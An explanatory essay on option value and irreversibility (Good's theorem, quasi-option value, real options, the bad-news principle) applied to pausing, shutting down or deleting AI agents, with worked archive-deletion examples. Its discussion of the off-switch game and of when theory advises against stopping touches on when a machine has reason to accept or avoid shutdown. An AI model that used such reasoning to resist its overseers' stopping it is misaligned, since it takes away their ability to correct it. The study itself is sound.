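# Shutdown as a Way to Preserve Option Value under Irreversibility and Uncertainty

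## What does it mean to say that stopping keeps options open?

Option value is the value of being able to choose later. A landowner who leaves an old forest standing this year can still fell it next year, but felling it now can't be undone by then. If the landowner may learn something in the meantime, such as the price of timber or the rarity of a bird that nests there, waiting can be the better plan even though felling the trees looks profitable today. Economists developed this reasoning for dams, factories and mines, and AI safety researchers have since applied it to machines that people can switch off. A machine that is unsure whether its next action is good, and could not undo it, may have a reason to stop or to let someone stop it.

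An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses between actions: a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. The overseer is the person or body with the authority to approve the agent's actions or stop it. An agent is uncertain when it does not know which of several possible situations it is in, and the standard theory represents its uncertainty by giving each situation a probability. The expected value of an action is then an average. One multiplies the worth of the action in each situation by the probability of that situation and adds up the results. An agent that always picks the action with the highest such average is an expected-value maximiser. (Philosophers usually write "expected utility", where utility measures how much the agent cares about an outcome. The arithmetic is the same.)

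Irreversibility is harder to define. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) observed that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working cannot get the afternoon back. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. By this definition, acting and waiting are both irreversible, so the word does not help anyone choose between them. Sunstein therefore distinguished two narrower ideas. The first, from environmental economics, is that when information is missing, it is worth giving something up to keep the flexibility to respond once it arrives. The second, from environmental ethics, is that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from others.

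The option-value argument depends on flexibility. Here, an action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would take resources worth about as much as what is at stake. Irreversibility comes in degrees. Deleting a file is almost fully reversible if there is a backup, but only partly reversible if a specialist has to recover the file for a large fee.

### An archive that somebody may need

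Suppose that a company asks a software agent to free some storage space, and the agent finds a large archive with no backup. With probability 0.8 nobody needs the archive, and deleting it is worth 10, in whatever unit the company uses to compare gains and losses. With probability 0.2 somebody does need it, and deleting it costs 30. Leaving the archive alone for good is worth 0. The expected value of deleting it now is

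0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2.

Since 2 is more than 0, an expected-value maximiser with only these two choices deletes the archive.

But the agent could also wait. The archive's owner is away today and by tomorrow will have said whether anybody needs it. A day's delay makes deletion worth 1 less in either case, so deleting tomorrow is worth 9 if nobody needs the archive and −31 if somebody does. An agent that waits for the answer will delete in the first case and leave the archive alone in the second, which gives an expected value of

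0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2.

Waiting is worth 5.2 more than deleting now, even though deleting now is a good bet and waiting loses some value. The whole gain comes from the one case in five in which the agent learns the answer and drops its plan, not from greater pessimism about the archive.

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it chooses. If the owner could have answered at once, the agent could have expected 0.8 × 10 = 8 instead of 2, so the answer is worth 6. Waiting for it reduces the payoff by 1 in the four cases out of five in which the agent goes on to delete. That is an average loss of 0.8, which leaves the gain of 5.2 above. (Economists use the name quasi-option value for the part of such gains that comes from expected learning once the agent has postponed the irreversible action.) Waiting can still be better if the owner is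 sometimes wrong. If the answer is wrong with probability *e*, regardless of which answer is correct, following it tomorrow is worth 7.2 − 13.4*e*, which stays above 2 until the owner is wrong about 39 percent of the time.

### Good's theorem

Philosophers had trouble explaining why free information helps with a choice, though it may seem obvious that it does. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) starts from a puzzle that A. J. Ayer published in 1957. Someone is considering a bet on a horse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many others. Ayer was criticizing the view that a probability is a logical relation between a claim and a body of evidence. On that view both probabilities are correct, so it is unclear why the bettor should prefer the one based on more evidence.

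In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility never lowers that utility by making a free observation before it chooses, and raises it if the observation might change its choice. Torsell credits earlier versions of the result to Frank Ramsey (in an unpublished note), Janina Hosiasson (1931) and Leonard Savage (1954).

The proof comes down to the order of two operations, as Skyrms shows in *The Value of Knowledge*. Let *e* stand for a possible result of the observation, P(*e*) for its probability, and EU(*a* | *e*) for the expected utility of an act *a* once the agent has learned *e*. Then

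Σₑ P(*e*) × maxₐ EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(*e*) × EU(*a* | *e*).

The left side is the average value the agent gets if it learns the result first and picks the best act for each one. The right side is the value it gets if it chooses without knowing the result, and so picks the single act with the best average. The left side is never smaller, because an agent that knows the result can still pick that same act. The two sides are equal only when one act is best whatever the result. For the archive, the left side is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and the right side is 2.

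One condition of Good's theorem is that the information must be free. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains that this means learning changes neither the agent's options nor how much it values their outcomes. The owner's answer is not free in this sense, because it comes a day late and the delay loses some value. The theorem therefore does not by itself show that the agent should wait. Waiting is better here because the answer is worth 6 and the delay loses only 0.8, but with other numbers waiting could be worse.

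The observation also must not disturb the thing in question. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott later asks whether it is still dry, Costello is sure that it is, because he lit it to check. An agent that deleted the archive to see whether anyone complained would be making the same mistake. It would get accurate information, but too late to use it in deciding whether to keep the archive.

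The agent must also be certain that it will revise its probabilities by conditionalization, the standard rule under which the new probability of a claim is its old probability given the evidence, and that it will then choose the act that is best by those new probabilities. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a brain parasite to make them believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, and who therefore has no reason to want the experiment. Neth argues that this problem matters for machines, because exact conditionalization is computationally intractable and a sophisticated machine would have grounds to doubt that it will always manage it.

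The guarantee also doesn't hold for every way of making decisions. Some theories let an agent give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and Neth notes that such an agent may turn down free information for fear that it will be misleading. The guarantee can also fail when other people are involved. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that the way others respond when somebody acquires information can leave people worse off. These exceptions don't apply to the archive example, where one agent with ordinary preferences asks one honest owner a question. They matter more when the agent is a machine and the information is a person's verdict on its plans.

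### The three ingredients

The case for waiting holds only if the action is irreversible, its value is uncertain, and information arrives in time for the agent to use it. The table shows the effect of changing one condition at a time while keeping the other numbers fixed.

| Version of the example | Delete now | Wait a day, then choose |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 2 | 7.2 |
| The agent can restore the archive at no cost | 8 | 7.2 |
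| The agent already knows that nobody needs it | 10 | 9 |
| The agent already knows that somebody needs it | −30 | 0 |
| The owner will not answer before the agent must choose | 2 | 1 |

If the agent can restore the archive without any loss, it should delete at once and restore the archive tomorrow if the owner objects. That plan is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, counting the extra day of space before a restoration as worth nothing. The agent still needs the owner's answer to know whether to restore, but it gains nothing by having that answer before the deletion instead of after it.

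In most real cases, restoration is possible but not free. Suppose that restoring the archive costs *r*. As long as *r* is below 30, the agent will pay it when somebody turns out to need the files, so deleting now is worth 8 − 0.2*r*. This equals the 7.2 from waiting when *r* is 4. If repair costs less than 4, the agent does better to delete now and fix any mistake, and if it costs more, the agent does better to wait. At 30, the repair costs as much as the harm, and deleting now is again worth 2. Waiting can therefore be better even when the action can be undone. In this example, a repair cost of less than half the expected prize is enough to make it better.

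Waiting can help only if the agent is uncertain about something that could change its decision, which is also the condition for a strict gain in Good's theorem. An agent that knows nobody needs the archive loses 1 by waiting. An agent that knows somebody needs it should leave it alone, and gets 0 whether it decides that today or tomorrow. If deletion were worth 10 in one case and 4 in the other, an agent that didn't know which case it was in would delete the archive whatever the owner said, so it would lose 1 by waiting.

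The timing of the information matters as much as its content. If the agent must choose tomorrow and the owner will still be away, waiting leads to the same gamble with each payoff lower by 1, which is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−31) = 1. Suppose instead that the agent can wait indefinitely, and each day of waiting lowers the payoff from acting by 1. Waiting *n* days for the answer is then worth 0.8 × (10 − *n*), which is more than the 2 from acting now if the owner replies within a week, but less if the reply takes eight days. To justify waiting, the agent therefore needs some idea of what it will learn and when, not just a hope that things will become clearer.

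### Stopping a machine

In the archive example, stopping means waiting a day. For a machine, it can mean a pause, a shutdown or deletion. A pause stops an agent but keeps its state, so it can resume where it left off. A shutdown ends its current run. Deletion destroys what is needed to run it again, which for an AI model is mainly its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

A developer can take a model out of service without destroying it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least the lifetime of the company. Its stated aim was to make sure that "we aren't irreversibly closing any doors". Anthropic can bring a model back from stored weights, which it could not do after deleting them. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process, on 5 January 2026,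 according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

The archive story also leaves out two questions. One is whose options stopping preserves. The agent that waits for the owner still makes the decision itself after hearing the answer. An agent that is shut down leaves the decision to someone else and may never act again. Deferral is an intermediate case, in which the agent proposes an action and the overseer either approves it or switches the agent off. Neth stresses that deferring to people is not the same as learning from them, which matters in the off-switch game, a model of a machine that can let a human veto its plans. An agent that learns can weigh the human's answer against everything else it knows, whereas an agent that defers must follow the answer even if the human is mistaken.

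The value of stopping also depends on whether anyone can undo the stop. A paused agent resumes tomorrow, hears that nobody needs the archive, and frees the space. After a shutdown, somebody has to restart the agent and pass on the owner's answer. If nobody does, the archive stays and the outcome is worth 0, less than the expected value of 2 from deleting at once. Waiting can also do permanent damage. If the disk fills up overnight and a long computation crashes, its unsaved results may be as hard to recover as a deleted archive.

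## How is the value of waiting calculated?

Governments use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to build things like dams and roads. An analyst estimates a project's expected gains and costs, discounts later amounts so that a gain next year counts for less than the same gain today, and subtracts the costs from the gains. The result is the project's net present value, which is how much better one expects to do by acting now than by never acting. The traditional rule is to go ahead if it is positive. Deleting the archive has a net present value of 2, so an agent that followed this rule would delete it today, even though waiting for the owner's answer is worth 7.2.

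In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), Henry considered a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often. This holds even if the planner is risk-neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its average payoff. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar argument about natural areas in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They called the value this method leaves out quasi-option value.

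Quasi-option value has "quasi" in its name because economists already used "option value" for a different quantity, related to how much people dislike risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, notes that this older quantity can be positive or negative. Quasi-option value is never negative and doesn't depend on risk aversion.

### The two-period model

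*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) sets out the argument with a tract of wild land and two periods, the present and the future. In each period the owner can leave the land wild or develop it, and development is permanent. B₁(0) is the first period's benefit if the land stays wild, and B₁(1) is the benefit if the owner develops it. The second period's benefits, B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ), also depend on θ, which stands for something the owner doesn't yet know, such as whether a plant on the land has medical uses. The owner learns θ before the second period begins.

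Developing now settles both periods at once, so its expected value is

B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)],

where E means the average over the possible values of θ. If the owner waits, they can look at θ and then pick whichever option is better. Waiting is therefore worth

B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

An analyst who forgets about learning will work out the average value of each option first and then pick the larger one. This analyst values waiting at

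B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

Quasi-option value is the difference between these two valuations of waiting:

E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

The value of waiting can't be negative, because of Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, one whose graph never bends downward, the average of the function's values is at least as large as its value at the average input. The function that returns the larger of two numbers is convex. Good's theorem relies on the same inequality.

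For the archive, where deleting tomorrow is worth 9 or −31 and leaving it alone is worth 0, the quasi-option value is

(0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0) − max{0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−31), 0} = 7.2 − 1 = 6.2.

This is slightly more than the 6 the answer would be worth today, because a mistaken deletion tomorrow would lose 31 instead of 30.

Two assumptions matter for this result. The first is independent learning, meaning that the owner of the land finds out θ whether or not they develop it. The second is that the choice is all-or-nothing, or that benefits rise in proportion to the amount of land developed. If the owner can develop any fraction of the land and benefits do not rise in proportion, quasi-option value is still non-negative, but it may no longer follow that someone who expects to learn more should develop less today. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher,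 2002) reviews such cases and argues that the prospect of learning usually does make people more cautious, and that the exceptions are somewhat special. Earlier economists had concluded that it often does not.

### Correcting a faulty calculation

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that quasi-option value is a correction for analysts who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages, rather than a separate benefit of preservation like clean water or rare birds. An analyst who has already accounted for what the owner will learn does not need to add it. Fisher later admitted that using averages may seem irrational, but wrote that it had been the practice of "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author".

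Fisher and Hanemann describe the correction as a shadow tax on development, a charge that appears only in the calculation. An agent that ignored the owner's answer would value deleting now at 2 and waiting at 1, so it would delete. If it subtracted the tax of 6.2 from the value of deleting now, it would get −4.2, which is less than 1, so it would wait. Waiting comes out ahead by 5.2, the same as in the full calculation.

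Applying the correction twice can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a day's delay reduces the payoff from deletion by 8 instead of 1. Waiting for the answer is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the agent should delete now for an expected 2. The quasi-option value is also 1.6, because without the answer the agent's best choice tomorrow would be to leave the archive alone, which is worth 0. An agent that adds this 1.6 to a value of waiting that already includes learning gets 3.2 and wrongly waits.

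Waiting can be the worse choice even when quasi-option value is positive. In the same example, with a delay cost of 8, quasi-option value is 1.6 but the net advantage of waiting is −0.4. In 1984 the economist Myrick Freeman argued that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused it with the net advantage of preserving over developing. Arrow and Fisher had left room for irreversible projects to be worthwhile. They wrote that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which one then weighs against the costs as usual.

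In a 1989 paper, Fisher and Hanemann calculated this correction for a partly hypothetical case involving a wild perennial relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Plant breeders might use the plant to create a corn crop that grows back every year, but only if its habitat survives. Fisher and Hanemann assumed that preserving the land had a 25 percent chance of producing such a benefit, worth at most $6.82 billion, and that development had a 90 percent chance of producing a benefit worth at most $7 billion. The expected future benefits were $3.111 billion for development and only $0.763 billion for preservation. Even so, the quasi-option value was $0.328 billion, so developing at once would be justified only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

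Estimates from real cases are scarce. The chapter on quasi-option value in the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified more conservation. But uncertainty had considerably less effect than more ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

### Traeger's rule

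An agent can't decide whether to wait from quasi-option value alone. Quasi-option value measures how much learning helps an agent that has already postponed the action, but it leaves out the value of still being able to act later if nothing new turns up. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, calls this omitted value simple option value and gives a decision rule that uses both. The rule depends on the values of four plans, which for the archive are as follows.

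| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) | 2 |
| Wait and learn | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 | 7.2 |
| Wait without learning | the larger of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−31) and 0 | 1 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 |

Each of the quantities in Traeger's rule is a difference between two of these values:

- Net present value is the value of acting now minus the value of never acting, or 2 − 0 = 2.
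- Simple option value is the value of waiting without learning minus the value of never acting, or 1 − 0 = 1.
- Quasi-option value is the value of waiting and learning minus the value of waiting without learning, or 7.2 − 1 = 6.2.

Traeger proved that the agent does strictly better to act now if, and only if,

net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value.

Adding the two option values cancels the value of waiting without learning and leaves the value of waiting and learning minus the value of never acting. Net present value is also measured against never acting, so the rule compares acting now with waiting to learn. For the archive, acting now is worth 2 and waiting to learn is worth 7.2, so the agent should wait.

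Leaving out simple option value can change the decision. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 at the start and then pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Its net present value is 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1. A payoff next period is worth a fraction *d* of the same payoff now. An investor who waits and learns the outcome will pay the cost only if the project will succeed, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 3 × *d* = 1.5*d*. Of this, *d* is simple option value and 0.5*d* is quasi-option value. The investor should wait if *d* is more than two-thirds. But someone who compared net present value with quasi-option value alone would never wait, because 0.5*d* is always less than 1.

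Simple option value matters so much here because the project is a good bet even without further information, and it will still be a good bet next period. An investor who passes it up today loses only the part of its net present value of 1 that disappears through delay.

### Real options

Financial economists reached a similar theory from another direction. A call option on a share gives its holder the right to buy the share at a fixed price, without any obligation to do so. In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treated the opportunity to build a factory in the same way. The firm has the right to pay for the factory and receive its profits, and it gives up that right by using it. Economists call such an opportunity a real option, because it concerns a practical step instead of a financial contract. (Suspending or abandoning a project can also be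 a real option.)

The Dixit-Pindyck option value is the gain from being able to postpone the decision, compared with having to decide now or never. In terms of Traeger's plans, it is

max{act now, wait and learn} − max{act now, never act}.

For the archive, the Dixit-Pindyck value is max{2, 7.2} − max{2, 0} = 5.2, the full amount by which waiting beats deleting now. If it is positive, the agent should wait. If it is zero, the agent can use the traditional rule and act when net present value is positive. This makes the Dixit-Pindyck value simpler to use for decisions, though Traeger points out that the agent can learn more about why waiting is worthwhile from quasi-option value and simple option value.

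The archive therefore has a quasi-option value of 6.2 and a Dixit-Pindyck value of 5.2. Economists disagreed for some years about whether the two concepts were the same. Fisher argued that they were, both in the 1997 working paper cited above and in a 2000 journal article. His intuition was that the right to postpone and the information gained by waiting make each other valuable. If he was right, environmental economists could use results from the much larger literature on investment.

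In *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (2005), Mensink and Requate replied that Fisher's proof was flawed. They split the Dixit-Pindyck value into quasi-option value and a "postponement value", the gain or loss from delaying without learning anything. For the archive, delaying without learning reduces the value from 2 to 1, so the postponement value is −1. Adding this to the quasi-option value of 6.2 gives the Dixit-Pindyck value of 5.2.

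The archive also shows an error in Fisher's algebra. He subtracted one maximum from another and cancelled the terms that appeared in both. This works if waiting is the better choice both with and without the owner's answer. But here the agent should wait with the answer and delete at once without it, so the two maxima come from different plans and the terms don't cancel.

*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) reports that Fisher conceded the point in 2005. It also works through an example from Dixit and Pindyck's book. A factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 now, and next year the price will change permanently to either 100 or 300, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now is worth 600, committing now to build next year is worth 545, and waiting to see the price before deciding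 is worth 773. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 773 − 600 = 173, and the quasi-option value is 773 − 545, or about 227. The two values differ by roughly 55, which is what the firm loses by delaying a year without learning anything.

Traeger gives a formula that covers every case, including those where acting now is best. The two option values are equal when acting without more information isn't worthwhile, either today or tomorrow. For example, if the probability that somebody needs the archive were 0.3 instead of 0.2, deleting it now would be worth −2 and deleting it tomorrow without an answer would be worth −3. Both option values would then be 0.7 × 9 = 6.3.

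The dispute did not change the advice about when to wait, since either method gives the right decision when used correctly. But the terms can still confuse readers. The OECD chapter defines "quasi-option value" as the value of waiting minus the better of acting now and never acting. For the archive, that formula gives 5.2, the Dixit-Pindyck value.

### The bad-news principle

In the simplest case, the size of the possible benefit has no effect on how readily an agent waits before taking an irreversible action, though a larger benefit might be expected to make it less willing to wait. Ben Bernanke, later the chair of the US Federal Reserve, proved a version of this result, now known as the bad-news principle, in a 1983 article on why business investment rises and falls so sharply.

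It follows from the archive example with letters in place of numbers. Let *p* be the probability that deletion is beneficial and *B* the size of the benefit. Let *q* = 1 − *p* be the probability that it is harmful and *H* the size of the harm. Waiting a day for the answer reduces the benefit by *c*. Acting now is worth *pB* − *qH*, and waiting is worth *p*(*B* − *c*). Waiting is better if

*p*(*B* − *c*) > *pB* − *qH*.

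The term *pB* appears on both sides. Removing it leaves

*qH* > *pc*.

The agent should therefore wait if the probability of harm times its size is greater than the probability of benefit times the loss from delay. For the archive, the first product is 0.2 × 30 = 6 and the second is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Waiting remains better as long as the loss from a day's delay is less than 6 / 0.8 = 7.5.

The benefit cancels out because the agent gets it under both plans. If the news is good, an agent that waited deletes the archive, and the delay is its only loss. The plans differ by more than that only if the news is bad. If deleting an unneeded archive were worth 1,000 instead of 10, acting now would be worth 794 and waiting would be worth 799.2, so the difference would still be 5.2.

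*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980), an early version of the 1983 article, gives a rule for an investor whose building costs rise over time. The investor should commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the next period's news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. Bernanke concluded that net present value is an unreliable guide to irreversible commitments. One can construct cases in which an investor should make an investment with a small positive present value but postpone another with an arbitrarily large one.

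The value of waiting offers an explanation for slumps in investment. Bernanke imagined an economy that imports energy, just after the exporting countries have formed a cartel. Firms can build machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it, and the right choice depends on how long the cartel will last. Even if both kinds of machine look profitable, firms may build neither until they know more.

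*More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) extends the argument to a firm whose profits can go up or down in every period. The firm should enter a market now, instead of waiting for profits to rise by one step, if the profits it would miss in the meantime exceed what it saves by paying the entry cost later. Profits after the rise don't affect the comparison, because the firm gets them either way. A government can therefore limit profits above the level at which firms would enter anyway without changing when they enter, even though the limit makes the project less valuable.

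The principle holds only if the benefit is large enough for the agent to act after good news. If *c* were greater than *B*, an agent that waited would never delete the archive, and waiting would be worth 0. The cost of delay must also be independent of the benefit, which often isn't true. If each day of delay loses 1 percent of the benefit, a benefit of 1,000 makes the cost of delay 10. That is more than 7.5, so the agent should act now. A large benefit can therefore justify acting at once, but only by raising the cost of delay.

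The table shows how the option values of the original archive change with the cost of a day's delay. Deleting now is worth 2 throughout.

| Cost of delay | Wait and learn | Quasi-option value | Simple option value | Dixit-Pindyck value | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 6 | Wait |
| 1 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 1 | 5.2 | Wait |
| 2 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0 | 4.4 | Wait |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Wait |
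| 7.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | Delete now |

As the loss from delay grows, quasi-option value first rises a little, because deleting the archive tomorrow without the answer becomes a worse prospect. Once the loss exceeds 2, an agent without the answer would leave the archive alone tomorrow, and quasi-option value then falls as the benefit of a delayed deletion shrinks.

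### Waiting with no fixed date for an answer

The archive owner's reply tomorrow will resolve all the uncertainty, but many investors never get such an answer. The price of copper changes every day, and an investor considering a copper mine could always wait a little longer. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out how profitable a project must become before it is worth starting.

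Let *F* be the fixed cost of the project and *V* the present value of its benefits if one started it today. McDonald and Siegel assumed that *V* follows geometric Brownian motion, a standard model of share prices in which the percentage changes over separate periods are random and independent of one another. Three numbers describe the situation, all of them annual rates:

- *r* is the interest rate at which the investor discounts later gains.
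- δ (delta) is the payout rate, or the share of the project's value that the investor misses each year by not having started it. The value *V* grows on average at the rate *r* − δ.
- σ (sigma) is the volatility, which measures how widely the yearly percentage changes in *V* are spread.

Suppose that a risk-neutral investor decides to start when *V* first reaches some level *C*. The investor will then gain *C* − *F*, but has to discount this gain because it comes later. For geometric Brownian motion the average discount is (*V*/*C*)^β, where β (beta) is a number greater than 1 that depends on *r*, δ and σ. The opportunity is therefore worth

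(*C* − *F*) × (*V*/*C*)^β.

A higher *C* makes the gain larger but also makes the investor wait longer for it. Setting the derivative with respect to *C* to zero gives the best level,

*C*\* = *F* × β/(β − 1).

The investor should start once the ratio of value to cost reaches β/(β − 1). The formula for β is

β = ½ − (*r* − δ)/σ² + √{[(*r* − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2*r*/σ²}.

If the interest and payout rates are both 4 percent, *r* − δ is zero and the formula becomes β = ½ + √(¼ + 0.08/σ²). At a volatility of 20 percent, σ² is 0.04, so β is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 and the required ratio is 2, which means the investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. At a volatility of 40 percent, β is about 1.37 and the required ratio is about 3.7. As volatility approaches zero, the ratio approaches 1, which is the traditional rule. Greater volatility raises the threshold because an investor who waits can avoid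 the loss if the value falls and still invest if it rises.

The right to wait is valuable even when a project would only break even today. With *V* equal to *F* and volatility at 20 percent, the formula gives the opportunity a value of (2*F* − *F*) × (½)² = 0.25*F*, or 25 cents per dollar of project cost. A working paper from four years earlier, McDonald and Siegel (1982), reports the same 25 cents for an interest rate of 2 percent, no average growth and a lower volatility. If the project's value falls by 5 percent a year on average, the figure drops to 6.3 cents.

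The working paper also covers opportunities that may suddenly disappear, for example because a competitor brings out a better product. The chance of this has the same effect as raising the interest rate while leaving the project's growth rate unchanged. If the project in the case with 20 percent volatility also has a 10 percent annual risk of becoming worthless, the required ratio falls from 2 to about 1.5, because investors who wait could lose the opportunity altogether.

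### Using the formulas for an AI agent

McDonald and Siegel's threshold is hard to apply to an AI agent's actions. Their formulas assume geometric Brownian motion, which has no jumps and never turns a positive value negative, and they describe this assumption as crucial. But the agent's estimate of an unfamiliar archive's value stays at 2 until the owner replies, then jumps to about 10 or −30. Volatility is also hard to estimate, because the archive has no record of past prices like those used for a copper mine.

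Calculating the threshold also requires a measurable value. A mining company can express its costs and revenues in money. An agent about to delete files, send an email or change a database would need to know how much the people affected care about the result, which may be what it is unsure about. It also has no market price to check its estimate against.

The two-period calculation needs less information, especially in its bad-news form, where the agent needs the probability of harm, the size of the harm and the cost of delay, but not the size of the benefit. Rough figures may be enough. With a harm of 30 and a delay cost of 1, waiting is better whenever the probability of harm is above 1/31, or about 3.2 percent, so the agent doesn't have to know whether the true probability is 10 percent or 40 percent. But if it puts the probability at 1 percent when it is really 20 percent, it will wrongly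 delete the archive. The calculation also assumes that the agent has thought of the possible harm.

Sometimes nobody can give a sensible probability. The OECD chapter discusses this problem for climate catastrophes, whose scale, timing and likelihood are all uncertain. It argues that option-value reasoning still applies if waiting might reveal something about the probabilities, but leaves open how far that reasoning can cover such cases. An agent without sensible probabilities may have good reason to wait but can't calculate how much waiting is worth.

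## When does the same theory advise against stopping?

An agent that leaves the archive alone today can still delete it tomorrow, so waiting keeps both options open. Many operations are harder to pause. If a steelworks lets a blast furnace go cold, the iron inside solidifies, and restarting it can take months of repairs. A shop that closes for a season loses staff and customers. When stopping is hard to undo, option value can be a reason to carry on, even at a loss.

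### Suspension, mothballing and abandonment

Economists began with the case in which stopping is free. In a 1985 article, McDonald and Siegel valued a firm that can shut down and restart at any time at no cost. Such a firm should run only on days when the price of its product covers its variable costs, such as fuel and wages, which it pays only while producing. It can decide each day separately because today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's.

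Michael Brennan and Eduardo Schwartz, also in 1985, studied a mine whose owner must pay to close it and pay again to reopen it. Moel and Tufano (1999) summarize the model in *When are real options exercised?*. A mine is open, temporarily closed or abandoned. The owner must pay for upkeep while the mine is temporarily closed, whereas an abandoned mine needs no upkeep but can never reopen. At a closed gold mine, for example, the owner may have to keep pumping water into the waste pond so that it doesn't dry out and release toxic dust. Economists call this temporary closure mothballing. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is to stop it but store its weights and current state, while deleting it corresponds to abandonment.

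### A service that loses money today

Suppose that a company's online service will lose 1 today. By tomorrow the company will know whether the service is worth 10 or −10 from then on, with equal probability, and it will find this out whether or not the service runs today. If the news is bad, it can stop tomorrow for free. Running the service today is therefore worth

−1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.

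If the company stops today, it will restart tomorrow only after good news, and it will then have to pay a restart cost. With a restart cost of 4, stopping is worth

0.5 × (10 − 4) = 3.

The company should keep running the service even though it is losing money and its average value tomorrow is zero. An analyst who replaced tomorrow's two values with their average would conclude that running loses 1 and stopping loses nothing, and would shut the service down. Ignoring future learning makes the company too quick to stop, just as it made the agent too quick to delete the archive.

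A general rule follows if *L* is today's loss, *p* the probability of good news, *G* the value of the service after good news and *k* the restart cost. Running is worth −*L* + *pG* and stopping is worth *p*(*G* − *k*), so running is better if

*pk* > *L*.

The size of the prize cancels out, as it did in the bad-news principle, provided that *G* is larger than *k*. The size of the possible loss tomorrow doesn't affect the choice either, because the company will avoid it under both plans. With *p* at 0.5 and *L* at 1, stopping is better if the restart cost is below 2. If a stopped service also costs *m* to maintain for the day, running is better if *pk* + *m* > *L*, so high upkeep is another reason to keep running.

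The result can change if running is dangerous. If today's run has a 10 percent chance of causing a permanent loss of 20, such as a leak of customers' private records, the expected value of running falls by 2.

| Restart cost | Stop today | Run today | Run today, with the risk of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 or more | 0 | 4 | 2 |

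With a restart cost of 4, the risk makes stopping worth 3 and running the service worth 2, so stopping is better. But if the company could never restart the service, it should keep the service running, because stopping would be worth 0. The chance of a permanent loss would have to exceed 20 percent to justify a permanent stop.

### The band between closing and reopening

Most firms face prices that keep rising and falling, rather than a single decisive piece of news, and they can stop or restart at any time. Avinash Dixit worked out the best policy for this case in a 1989 article on when firms should enter and leave a market. The firm should start when the price rises to a high threshold and stop when it falls to a low one. When the price is between the two, a running firm keeps running and an idle firm stays idle.

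The prices at which a firm should enter and leave a market can be far apart. Suppose a firm has running costs of 1 a year and must pay 4 to enter the market. It can leave for free but must pay the 4 again to return. The interest rate is 2.5 percent, and the price follows the random process that McDonald and Siegel used for investment projects, with 10 percent volatility and no average growth. If the price were certain to stay constant, the firm should enter at any price above 1.10, which covers running costs and interest on the 4, and leave at any price below 1. In Dixit's model, it should enter only when the price rises to about 1.47 and leave only when it falls to about 0.77. An active firm should therefore accept losses of up to about 23 percent of its running costs before leaving. Even if the entry cost were only 0.04, a hundredth as much, the exit price would be about 0.94.

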